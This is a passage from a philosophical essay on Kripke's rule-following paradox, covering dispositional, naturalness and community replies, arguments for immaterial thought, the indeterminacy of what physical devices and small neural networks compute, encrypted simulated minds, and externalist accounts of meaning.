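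Kripke applied this to the suggestion that a person who means addition is like a machine that embodies it. If "machine" stands for a program, an abstract list of instructions, the sceptic can ask what makes it the program that Ada is following. If it stands for a physical object, the object can handle only finitely many inputs and can break down. Nobody can tell a breakdown from correct working without knowing what the designer intended, because, as Kripke remarks, the designer might have planned for the wires to melt or the gears to slip.

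An adding machine that has lost its carrying tooth shows 32 for 17 + 25. If it came from an accountant's office, it is broken. But a cipher office might have filed the tooth off the same model because its clerks need it to show 32. The two machines could be physically identical, so an engineer who examined them would find no difference, even though only the accountant's machine is giving wrong answers.

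The engineer could still say that neither machine contains a part that compares numbers with 57, so neither goes through the steps of Kripke's definition. Researchers have similarly examined the inner workings of small neural networks trained on modular addition. Examining a mechanism rules out many rival rules, but not those that differ only beyond the machine's range, and it does not show which of the machine's movements are faults.

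### Ideal conditions

Defenders of the dispositional view usually reply that the only dispositions that matter are those Ada would display if nothing got in the way. They say she would give the right sum for enormous numbers if she lived long enough and had the memory for it.

Simon Blackburn compared this with a glass. We say that a glass would break if someone struck it on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although no glass could survive the journey. In 1989 Boghossian thought that a reply of this kind might succeed. We accept that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, although nobody knows everything that would be true if molecules were as the ideal gas laws suppose. He admitted that some idealisations prove nothing. For example, a tortoise cannot overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster. But he held that Kripke had to show that the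 idealisation about Ada is one of these.

Boghossian later took on that task himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2015 that the glass needs no change in its nature to break on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person might need a brain as large as the universe to add numbers beyond a certain size. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion. This would seem right to me if Ada had to hold the whole number in her head. Column addition does not require that, and Jared Warren has built a reply on this fact.

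Errors are harder to idealise away. The theorist has to describe conditions under which a person applies a word only to what it means, without mentioning meaning or belief, since these are what the theory is supposed to explain. Boghossian argued that this is impossible because of how beliefs depend on one another. In his example, Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks "magpie". He might believe that magpies look like that, or that only magpies live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has declared this bird a magpie. Endlessly many beliefs could lead to the same mistake. To describe conditions free of all of them, the theorist would need to say in physical terms what it is to have a belief with a certain content, and a theorist who could do that would no longer need the dispositional theory.

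The argument also applies to sums, since Ada may write 5 because she thinks the examiner wants it. It is a strong objection to defining good conditions by listing what must be absent, but a weaker one to picking them out by some general physical feature, such as whether the brain is doing what evolution selected it to do. Boghossian allowed that proper functioning might supply a standard for how a person ought to respond, if someone could specify it without circularity.

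### Warren's dispositional account

The most discussed recent attempt is Jared Warren's 2020 paper. He deals with huge numbers by breaking the task into steps. As Guardo explains, Ada may not be disposed to give 3,997 immediately when asked for 1,091 + 2,906, but she is disposed to reach it column by column. With numbers of a trillion digits she would die partway, but for each column she is disposed to complete the step correctly when she has the two digits and the carry in front of her. Warren calls these dispositions, taken together, a composite disposition to give the sum.

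Analysing addition column by column is a real advance. Any column after the first has one of ten digits on top, one of ten below, and either a carry or none, which makes 200 cases. Ada can manage all of them, and together they determine the answer to every sum. A sceptic may define a rule that matches ordinary addition for a trillion columns and then puts 5, but if Ada were given the next column, she would treat it like any other. She would not need a giant brain to do that, because she would be working with only two digits and a possible carry.

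But Smith has composite dispositions too, and hers lead to the wrong sums. Warren accepts that the problem of finitude comes down to the problem of error. To deal with error, he adds three conditions, which Berg (2025) sets out in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*. The circumstances must be *normal*, meaning that nothing inside or outside Ada is interfering with her general mental functioning, so her answers when drunk or exhausted do not count. Her disposition must be *general*, meaning that she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of such circumstances. It must also be *stable*, meaning that as she makes more independent attempts, the proportion of other answers tends to zero. If all three conditions hold, she means addition.

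Berg objects that the stability condition allows deviant rules. Suppose that Ada attempts 68 + 57 many times and writes 125 every time. The sceptic proposes that she means a rule on which the correct answer is 5 on prime-numbered attempts (the second, third, fifth and so on) and 125 on all the others. On this proposal, she makes 25 mistakes in her first 100 attempts and 168 in her first 1,000. Her error rate falls to about 8% by the millionth attempt and tends to zero, because primes become rarer. So her answers are stable for the deviant rule as well as for addition.

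Warren could ask instead for the rule that fits Ada's answers best. That would exclude the rule about primes, but it would also select a rule that counts all her slips as correct, because no rule fits a person's answers better than one that does this.

Guardo asks a more basic question in what he calls the Privilege Argument. Ada is disposed to say one thing when rested and another when drunk. Why do her rested dispositions determine what she means? The theorist cannot answer that they give the right sums, because he has not yet established which sums are right. Warren appeals to the circumstances in which human mental capacities evolved and developed. This explains why the presence of oxygen does not count as interference, even though Ada would answer very differently without it. But it doesn't obviously explain why such circumstances should fix the meaning of a sign that people invented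 a few hundred years ago.

Another problem is what counts as the same question. Lane objects in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that dispositional theories take for granted what makes two marks signs of the same type. Berg's example is "bank", which a speaker may use for a building one day and a riverside the next. If she says that the shop is beside the bank, and it is beside the river but not the building, she may have said something true about the riverside or something false about the building. We cannot tell which by counting her utterances of "bank".

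The main objection in the Stanford entry is that Warren's conditions don't exclude the possibility that Ada means some odd function and gives the wrong answer for it every time. I think this is less damaging than it looks. If meaning addition *is* having a certain disposition, there is no such possibility, just as nothing could be H₂O without being water. A critic can fairly demand a reason to accept the identity, which is Guardo's question again.

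Smith, who remains the best test, is sober and rested but drops the carry every time, so on Warren's account she does not mean addition. Henry Jackman (2024) argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that match each word with a single disposition, and that a theory which considers all of a speaker's dispositions together can survive them. Such a theory helps with Smith. If she counted out 19 marbles and another 19 and found 38, she would probably be dismayed and take back her answer. The cipher clerk would not, because marbles have nothing to do with her work. An observer who knew these dispositions could tell the two apart without first knowing what either means by "+".

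Appealing to a speaker's second thoughts does not always help. A timid pupil may take back a right answer when a confident friend contradicts her. A theorist then has to explain why Smith's second thoughts reveal what she meant and the pupil's do not, which again means preferring some dispositions over others.

### Natural properties and simplicity

Most people's first reaction to quus is that it is a silly rule. The philosopher David Lewis thought that this reaction, properly understood, solves the problem. In a 1983 paper he held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things which share them really are alike. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural. Adding is less natural than that, but more natural than quadding, whose definition needs an extra "or". Lewis held that when a person's behaviour fits several rules equally well, she means the most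 natural of them.

Kripke had already rejected a more basic version, which appeals to simplicity. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for "Ada means plus" and "Ada means quus" to be hypotheses about. Lewis can escape this objection because he takes naturalness to be part of what *makes* it true that Ada means plus, not just evidence for it. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that Ada knows what she means without comparing the naturalness of rules, but this is inconclusive, because we often know things without knowing what makes them true. James Shaw's 2023 book, the subject of a symposium in 2025, keeps Lewis's idea without his metaphysics. Shaw argues that addition is, in the everyday sense of the words, the most regular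 and uniform way of continuing the sums that Ada has clearly got right.

I think this is the most promising reply to the sceptic where the rival rules differ only in cases that nobody will ever reach. Scientists need something like this preference for less contrived descriptions anyway. All the emeralds that anyone has examined are grue as well as green, and a physicist who predicts that those examined next year will be green is preferring the less contrived description. If that preference is legitimate in physics, it is hard to see why it would be illegitimate when applied to Ada.

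Appealing to simplicity helps much less when someone makes mistakes. Addition without carrying is also a simple function, and it fits Smith's answers better than addition does. Shaw's formula refers to the answers that are clearly good, but to apply it, someone must already be able to tell which answers those are.

### Agreement with other people

Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, conceded to the sceptic that no fact about Ada considered by herself makes it true that she means addition. He suggested that we instead have a useful practice of saying that Jones means addition by "+" when his answers agree with ours often enough and his mistakes are not as bizarre as answering 5 for 68 + 57. The practice is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples has good reason to find a grocer who counts as she does.

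Some philosophers went further and held that correctness consists in agreement. On this account, Smith is wrong because everyone else writes 38. But as Boghossian shows, people tend to make the same mistakes. If one man mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, so will 17,000 others with the same eyes in the same light. The theory implies that they are all correct and that "horse" means "horse or cow". Wright (1984), who had given the community a central place in an earlier book on Wittgenstein, also held that a community ultimately fares no better than a single speaker with respect to objective meaning.

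Kripke's milder version avoids this result because it doesn't define truth as agreement. But it still needs there to be a right and a wrong way to apply the test. The sceptic can point out that the community has compared only finitely many answers, and ask why "agree" means agree rather than some quus-like relation that counts 5 as agreeing with 125 from next Tuesday. Someone who no longer accepts that there are facts about which rule people follow can't reply that people use the word "agree" according to a different rule.

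Other people may still matter in a less direct way. Claudine Verheggen, building on Donald Davidson's work, argues that a person could not have the idea of being mistaken without having talked with someone else about things they can both observe. Her claim is about what a thinker needs in order to mean anything at all, and it doesn't provide a formula for working out what a given thinker means.

### Meaning as a basic fact

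Perhaps the fact that Ada means addition cannot be analysed into facts of another kind. Kripke called this move desperate and complained that it leaves this unanalysable state completely mysterious. It does not explain how a finite mind could be in a state that settles the answer to infinitely many sums.

Boghossian replied that this is the weakest point in Kripke's case. Even if every attempt to reduce meaning to something else fails, it does not follow that there is no such thing as meaning. Kripke would also need to show either that only the facts of natural science are real or that the idea of a basic fact of meaning is incoherent, and Boghossian found neither argument in the book. John McDowell argues that the state seems so mysterious because the sceptic treats whatever Ada has in mind as one more sign that needs interpreting. On his view, interpretations come to an end, and to understand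 "+" is to be able to use it without interpreting it first.

Boghossian thinks the circle he found in his work on inference, where applying a rule already seems to require an inference, also threatens the idea that meaning is a basic fact. Alexander Miller, who takes it to be a basic fact that Ada's intention concerns addition and not quaddition, answers in a 2024 book that a trained person applies the rule directly, without an inference. This is a plausible description of adding. Boghossian's objection has force only if every step guided by a rule must contain a second step. Nobody could then take any step, so that account is probably mistaken.

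Someone can accept basic facts about meaning and still hold that physical facts fix thought. Meaning could supervene on the physical even if no one can state the connection in physical terms. Boghossian, however, argued in 2015 that if meaning is determinate, it cannot supervene on facts that leave meaning out. Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2024, on Kripkean grounds, that what our thoughts are about does not supervene on the physical.

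### Ross's argument for immaterial thought

James Ross, an American philosopher who drew on Aristotle and Aquinas, had reached a conclusion of this sort in an article of 1992, "Immaterial Aspects of Thought". His argument is short:

1. Some thinking is determinate. When Ada adds, what she does is addition and no other function.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way. Whatever it does is compatible with more than one function.
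3. So some thinking is not a wholly physical process.

Goff (2021), in *Can Calculators Add? Can Brains Add?*, gives a similar argument using a calculator that cannot handle numbers above 100. He holds that there is no fact about whether it computes plus or a version of quus that differs from plus above 100. He says the same of every other calculator and every brain, since they all have some limit. But he also holds that there is a fact about which function he has in mind when he does mathematics. He concludes that his mathematical thought does not reduce to the working of his brain, and he attributes the difference to the distinctive character of conscious thinking.

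Critics of both arguments suspect that they wrongly infer that there is no fact of the matter from observers' inability to tell what it is. In the comments on Goff's post, Alex Popescu points out that engineers know how the calculator works inside, so they do not have to guess from the numbers on the display. Popescu attributes any uncertainty about the mechanism or the laws that govern it to our ignorance, not to a gap in the facts. Peter Dillard made the same charge against Ross in 2011.

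Edward Feser, Ross's best-known defender, answered Dillard in 2013 and returned to the argument in his book *Immortal Souls* (2024). He denies that the argument depends on anyone's ignorance. Kripke's sceptic allows us to know every physical fact about the calculator. In Feser's view, someone who knew all this still could not say which function it computes, because the physical facts taken together are consistent with more than one.

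Feser is right that the argument does not simply confuse knowledge with fact, because its premise is not just that we happen not to know the function. But his reply assumes that if the physical facts fixed the function, a person who knew them could work it out from them alone. This is a substantial assumption, since someone could know every fact about the movements of H₂O molecules without being able to deduce, from those facts alone, that they are what people call water. Ross and Feser therefore need a further premise to get from "nobody could read the function off the physical facts directly" to "nothing physical fixes it". The failure of dispositional theories so far is only modest support for such a premise.

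The argument also depends on which physical facts we consider. The accountant's adding machine and the cipher office's could be exactly alike and still differ in their histories. Ross can reply that this difference comes from the thoughts of the people who bought them, which must already have been determinate. But a brain also has a history and surroundings, and these don't depend on a purchaser's thoughts. Premise 2 is not secure until somebody shows that they cannot determine which rule the brain follows.

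Ross and Feser defend premise 1 by arguing that no one can consistently deny it. If nobody really reasons by *modus ponens*, they argue, then nobody ever argues validly, including anyone who argues against Ross. This is a good reply to the claim that our thoughts have no content at all. But suppose that Ada's "if" is indeterminate between the ordinary word and a deviant one, "quif", which differs from it only in sentences too long for anyone to think. Every argument she can construct is valid on either reading. So valid argument requires less determinacy than premise 1 claims, and possibly no more than a brain could have.

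Ross replies that we must already have both "if" and "quif", or plus and quus, firmly in mind to describe the difference between them, so our own thought about them is determinate. It certainly seems so to the thinker. *Kripkenstein's Monster* (Lawson 2025) traces the paradox to a conflict between a method that takes the contents of our own minds for granted and one that begins with empirical data and common sense. Ross uses the first method. A physicalist who uses the second will say that Ada's confidence that she means plus for all numbers is one more thing to explain, and that a machine that could state and apply the laws of arithmetic might print the same claim.

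Calling the thought immaterial does not by itself solve the problem. Kripke's sceptic also considered sensations, images and unanalysable mental states, and asked of each why it should make 125 the right answer rather than 5. Aristotelians answer that an intellect that understands addition possesses the form of addition itself, not a sign for it, so there is nothing left to interpret. McDowell's reply is similar but does not require an immaterial intellect.

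## Which computation a physical device performs

Goff doubted that the physical facts about a calculator determine which function it computes, because some numbers are too large for it to handle. The same doubt arises for a device so small that an observer can test it on every kind of input it can receive.

### One gate, two functions

Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computing, describes a device with two input wires and one output wire. The output is 5 to 10 volts if both inputs exceed 5 volts, 0 to 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and 2.5 to 5 volts otherwise. To treat these voltages as the digits 0 and 1, an engineer has to choose a dividing line. If she puts it at 5 volts, only the high range counts as 1, but if she puts it at 2.5 volts, the middle range does too.

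| Inputs | Output | Line at 5 volts | Line at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

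If the line between 0 and 1 is drawn at 5 volts, the device is an AND gate, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the line at 2.5 volts, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same device is an OR gate. A physicist who had measured everything about the device would know the first two columns of the table, but she could not tell from them where to draw the line.

She could correctly reply that the device computes the three-valued function in the first two columns, and that AND and OR are just two coarser descriptions of it. But this does not help her to recognise a mistake. Suppose that a part wears out, and the output for one high and one low input drops from the middle range to the low range. The device still works as an AND gate, which should give 0 here, because low still counts as 0. An OR gate should give 1, so the device has failed as an OR gate. As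 with the adding machine that had lost its carrying tooth, nobody can tell whether this is a fault without knowing what the device is for.

Ordinary gates have a similar ambiguity. Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, but they can also let it stand for 0, which turns every AND gate into an OR gate. However, a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry still adds correctly when the digits assigned to the two voltages are swapped throughout. So the physical facts narrow down what a device computes more for some devices than for others.

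### Stones and walls

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that the physical facts about a device barely limit which computations it can be said to perform. Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that observers assign computation to objects, and that physicists could not discover it in them.

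Putnam gave a more careful argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a stone on a windowsill warms by a degree a minute, from 10 degrees to 13, and a traffic light changes from red to green to amber and back to red. If "red" stands for 10 or 13 degrees, "green" for 11 and "amber" for 12, the laws of physics guarantee that the stone goes through the traffic light's states in the right order. Putnam argued that ordinary objects never return to exactly the same state, because outside influences keep changing them, so someone could match an object's states to any sequence of states in this way.

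It is harder to claim that a stone runs a program with inputs and outputs, because a stone does not produce the outputs. Putnam held that any object that does produce the right outputs runs every program that would have produced them. On that view, when Ben remembers that 17 + 25 is 42, he runs Ada's procedure for carrying the ten just as much as she does.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's list matches only what the stone happened to do. To run a program, an object would also have to go through the right states if it started in a different state or received a different input. If the stone had started at 13 degrees, which is red on the list, it should have moved to a temperature listed as green, but it would have warmed to 14, which is not on the list. A pedestrian can also press a button to change the traffic light early, and nothing about the stone corresponds to that button.

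Chalmers found that this requirement alone was too weak. If the stone contained a reliable clock and a dial that stayed wherever someone set it, a longer list could satisfy all the conditionals for any program without inputs. The states of most interesting programs have parts, so he also required each part to correspond to a separate part of the object. In Ada's procedure, the units digit, the carry and the tens digit are separate, and changing only the carry must change the tens digit. Few objects meet this condition by chance when a program has thousands of parts that affect one another. This seems to answer Putnam and Searle well, and it restores the difference between Ada and Ben.

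It also means that what a device computes depends partly on things that never happen. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a simple artificial brain responding to a visual stimulus and recorded the activity of every neuron. They then played the recordings back into the same neurons, which removed the alternatives that Chalmers requires. In one special case, the playback made no difference to the ongoing activity. They were challenging the view that the right computations produce consciousness, but the case also bears on how to tell whether a device is computing. If Chalmers is right, an observer cannot tell from a recording of the neurons' activity alone whether they were computing anything. She also needs to know how they are wired, or what they would do if she disturbed them.

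None of this settles what Shagrir's gate computes. The table covers every possible pair of inputs, so all the conditionals hold wherever the engineer draws the line. Chalmers can accept this, since he claimed only that an object does not run every program and allowed that it may run more than one. But to tell whether the worn gate has made a mistake, we need to know which of the two functions it is supposed to compute.

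### A microprocessor in the laboratory

Real devices have far more parts than a gate, which might make it easier or harder to work out what they do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this with the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A group of enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. From this they built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to simulate the chip starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the results with standard neuroscience methods.

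They knew what success would look like, because electrical engineering students learn how such chips work. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add, the chip sends numbers from its registers (small internal stores) to a unit that adds them, then stores the result.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording applied the same method to a microprocessor, disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether three games still started. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed is part of something like an adder, which the game happened to use while starting up, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude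 that it is specific to Donkey Kong.

Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as some neurons respond to brightness. But the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in producing the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether adding one signal's past improves a prediction of another signal based on its own past. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

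A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors together did better. It reduced the activity during Space Invaders to six patterns, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could recognise these patterns only because they already knew what 25 of the chip's signals were for.

The experiment was a hard test of the methods in some respects, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also warn against generalising freely from chips to brains. The failure of these particular methods does not show that nobody could work out what the chip does. Jonas and Kording suggest that a researcher who understood binary numbers well might find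 an adder by looking for one. She would then be using outside information about arithmetic and how people build machines to do it.

Later responses have mostly proposed ways to supply such information. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the analysis lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that more data would not have helped. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) uses the same chip to train a program, on many examples with known answers, to work out which parts influence which. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that a successful description must preserve both which function a circuit computes and how it computes it. Jonas and Kording could take their standard of success from a textbook, but nobody has an equivalent textbook for a brain.

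### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

Artificial neural networks have no textbook either, since a training algorithm sets their weights, not an engineer with a plan. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations fit a network so small that a computer can check almost all of them. It had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. One of several ways to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and accept either case.

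Méloux and colleagues used two strategies. In the first, they removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly by themselves. For each part, they then looked for ways of dividing every neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that each neuron acted as a logic gate. They found 535.8 ways per part on average, or 45,543 in total.

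Their other strategy was to start with a formula for XOR and look for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they copied the state of those neurons from one run of the network into another and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas, and both passed perfectly, at a total of 159 places in the network.

Shagrir's gate makes these numbers less surprising. Suppose that a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as true, and an AND gate if we count only 2 as true. A few such choices in each layer multiply into hundreds of readings.

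If several parts of a network can each compute XOR alone, the network may just be redundant, like an aircraft that can fly on either of two engines. We could then report the redundancy as a fact about the network without choosing between the parts. The different readings of a single part are more troubling, because they attribute different steps to the same neurons.

When the number of neurons in each layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training the network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, but not to one. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues do not claim to have shown the same for large language models. They also found 3,209 parts of a bigger network, which they had trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, that could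 each do the work of its last few layers.

In their view, choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because it is hard to justify rejecting a quite different explanation only for involving one more neuron. They suggest we may not need to choose for some purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that each network has a single ideal explanation. Other explanations are better or worse depending on how closely their intermediate values match the network's activations, layer by layer. By this standard, "the neuron adds its inputs" is better than both AND and OR, because only adding gives 0, 1 and 2. The standard rules out many readings, but an explanation that matches every activation exactly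 may be little more than a copy of the network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be shorter than what they explain. Anyone who shortens an explanation has to decide which differences between activations to ignore, and that brings back the choice between AND and OR.

### When the translation does the work

Copying states between runs is a version of Chalmers's test, because it shows what the network would have done in a different state. Real networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers no longer insist that each step of an algorithm has its own neurons. Instead, they use a function called an alignment map to translate the activations into a new set of numbers, swap some of these between runs, and then translate back. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, every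 algorithm for a task fits every network that performs that task.

The proof requires five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
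5. The network gives the right answers.

Assumptions 2 and 3 explain most of the result. If every input produces a different state in the network, the map can in effect identify the input from that state, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select a state that leads to the same answer. Because the map carries out this computation, the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm they tested has one intermediate step, which checks the order in which the names appear. They looked for it in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest never learned the task. Yet with a complex enough map, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before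 any training, when their weights were still random and they could not do the task.

With a simpler map, which could only rotate or reflect the activations, the results were more believable. The fit improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are drawn to the conclusion that simple maps show what is really in the network, but they say they cannot justify it formally. Some networks seem to store information in ways that simple maps miss, so a researcher who rules out complex maps to avoid finding algorithms that aren't there may also miss algorithms that the network does implement.

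A further experiment suggests a way to rule out some maps. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set. A map that matched the network's own method should have worked for new names too, so this test detects maps that merely memorise. But it does not identify a single correct map, and the complex maps had already passed a weaker version of the test, which used new sentences with familiar names.

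For the same reason, Chalmers's answer to Putnam depends on requiring that the parts of a program match separate parts of the object. Without that requirement, or some other limit on the translation, almost any algorithm may pass even a test that intervenes on the network.

### A mind under encryption

Even if only one translation is correct, it may be impossible to find in practice. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, raised an extreme case in a talk described in the forum post *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* He asked whether a simulated brain would be conscious if it ran in encrypted form and someone had lost the key.

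Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version uses a secret odd number, say 101, as the key. To encrypt a bit, we add a multiple of 101 to a small number, which is even for a 0 and odd for a 1. For example, 5154 is 3 + (51 × 101) and 207 is 5 + (2 × 101), so both stand for 1. To decrypt a number, we divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is even or odd.

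Someone who does not know the key can still add the two encrypted digits. The sum of 5154 and 207 is 5361, which leaves a remainder of 8, so it stands for 0. Their product is 1,066,878, which leaves a remainder of 15, so it stands for 1. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so the person has found both the 0 and the 1 to carry without knowing that the sum was 1 + 1. Every program can be built from steps like these. Secure versions of the encryption use far larger numbers.

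Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, developed Aaronson's case into an argument in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025). She is mainly concerned with what the simulated mind believes. Her main assumptions are these:

1. Each physical state of the universe goes with exactly one mental state, so the mental supervenes on the physical.
2. A digital computer running the right program can have a mind.
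3. Secure homomorphic encryption is possible, and no computer that physics allows could break it in a reasonable time.
4. Encrypting the program does not remove the mind if the key is close by.
5. Moving the key away, a centimetre at a time, does not remove it either.
6. Nor does destroying the key once it is far away.
7. What the mind believes does not depend directly on the distant past, when someone made the key.

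The physical state of the computer therefore fixes what the mind believes, but nobody could work out those beliefs from it in a reasonable time. Computer scientists call a time reasonable if it does not grow too steeply as the problem gets bigger. Trying every key takes twice as long for each binary digit added to the key. At 128 digits, a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years.

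The argument separates the claim that physical facts determine thought from the claim that an observer can read thought off them. It also shows how much outside information can help, because anyone who kept a copy of the key could easily decrypt the beliefs. Several of the assumptions are open to doubt, since nobody has proved that such encryption is secure and many philosophers reject assumption 2 or assumption 7.

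Taylor goes further, arguing that the mind has access to its own beliefs, so if nobody can efficiently compute them from physics, there may be more to reality than physics, either more computing power or more information. J Bostock, commenting on the post, saw no reason why an observer who knew the physical state of his brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Bostock seems right. A large number determines its prime factors even if nobody can find them, and we do not conclude that the factors are something beyond the number. The encrypted program produces the beliefs by itself, and extra computation is needed only to translate them for someone else.

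Assumption 6 faces a more serious difficulty. In the toy example, 5154 and 207 leave remainders of 4 and 1 when divided by 103, so with 103 as the key they stand for 0 and 1. Their sum leaves a remainder of 5, which stands for 1, and their product leaves 4, which stands for 0. The same arithmetic on the same numbers therefore computes 1 + 1 under one key and 0 + 1 under the other. If someone has destroyed both keys, it is hard to see what makes one of these the sum the computer did.

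Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use a simple scheme of this sort to show that for any two inputs, someone can construct a single encrypted text that decrypts to either, depending on the key. One input might be a video of a person asking your name, the other a video of a cat playing with yarn. The computer does exactly the same thing in both cases, but a person would have very different experiences. Wegloop and Vach conclude that a program cannot simulate a particular person's consciousness. That follows only if similar outward behaviour is the sole reason for expecting similar experience, and they accept that there may be other reasons. Their scheme is also not secure, and somebody has to construct the double meaning deliberately, because a long text encrypted with a short key will almost always decrypt to nonsense under any other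 key.

Adele Lopez, another commenter, suggested setting consciousness aside and considering a simulated robot that senses its simulated surroundings and draws simple conclusions. She wrote that many mappings from physical states to the robot's knowledge would satisfy the formal requirements, including some perverse ones. In practice, we can exclude the perverse ones by preferring mappings with a short description. Taylor replied that she had assumed there was a real mapping, known or not, and conceded that this assumption might fail if the facts are indeterminate.

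A preference for short descriptions works well against the claim that stones and walls run programs. The list that matches a warming stone's states to a traffic light's needs a new entry for every minute, so for a long program the list would be as long as the whole run. The preference also counts against the maps used to find an algorithm in a random network, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled point at which a map becomes too complex. It does not make the encrypted mind easier to read, because a short description can still take trillions of years to find. It also does not settle what Shagrir's gate computes, because a dividing line at 5 volts is no more complicated than one at 2.5 volts.

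## How meaning depends on surroundings and history

What Shagrir's gate is connected to might make it an AND gate or an OR gate, although nothing inside it does. Suppose its output wire runs to a lock that opens only above 5 volts. The lock then opens only when both inputs are high, so an engineer could reasonably call the gate an AND gate. If the lock opened at 2.5 volts, the same gate would be working as an OR gate.

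Many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and some think it also depends on the thinker's past. They argue for this view, called externalism, by imagining pairs of people whose bodies are exactly alike but whose thoughts seem to differ.

### Three pairs of duplicates

Hilary Putnam described the best-known pair in 1975. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, which Putnam called XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst as well. Suppose that Ada lives in 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, and that she has a duplicate on Twin Earth who also says "Water is good for you". Putnam held that Ada is talking about H₂O and her twin about XYZ. If a visitor brought Ada a glass of XYZ and she called it water, she would be wrong, though she could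 not find this out. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two could not really be exact duplicates, but the story works equally well with a metal that the body doesn't contain.)

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that "water" already meant H₂O before chemists analysed it, because the chemists discovered what water was and did not change the meaning of the word. If Putnam is right, what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on the stuff around her.

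In a 1979 example from Tyler Burge, a man has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years and believes many true things about it. He comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints, including the one in his thigh. In that community, his belief is true, and it is not about arthritis. The first man feared a disease and took the doctor to have corrected him about it, which counts against the objection that he was mistaken only about a word. On Burge's view, what someone thinks depends partly on how other people use their words.

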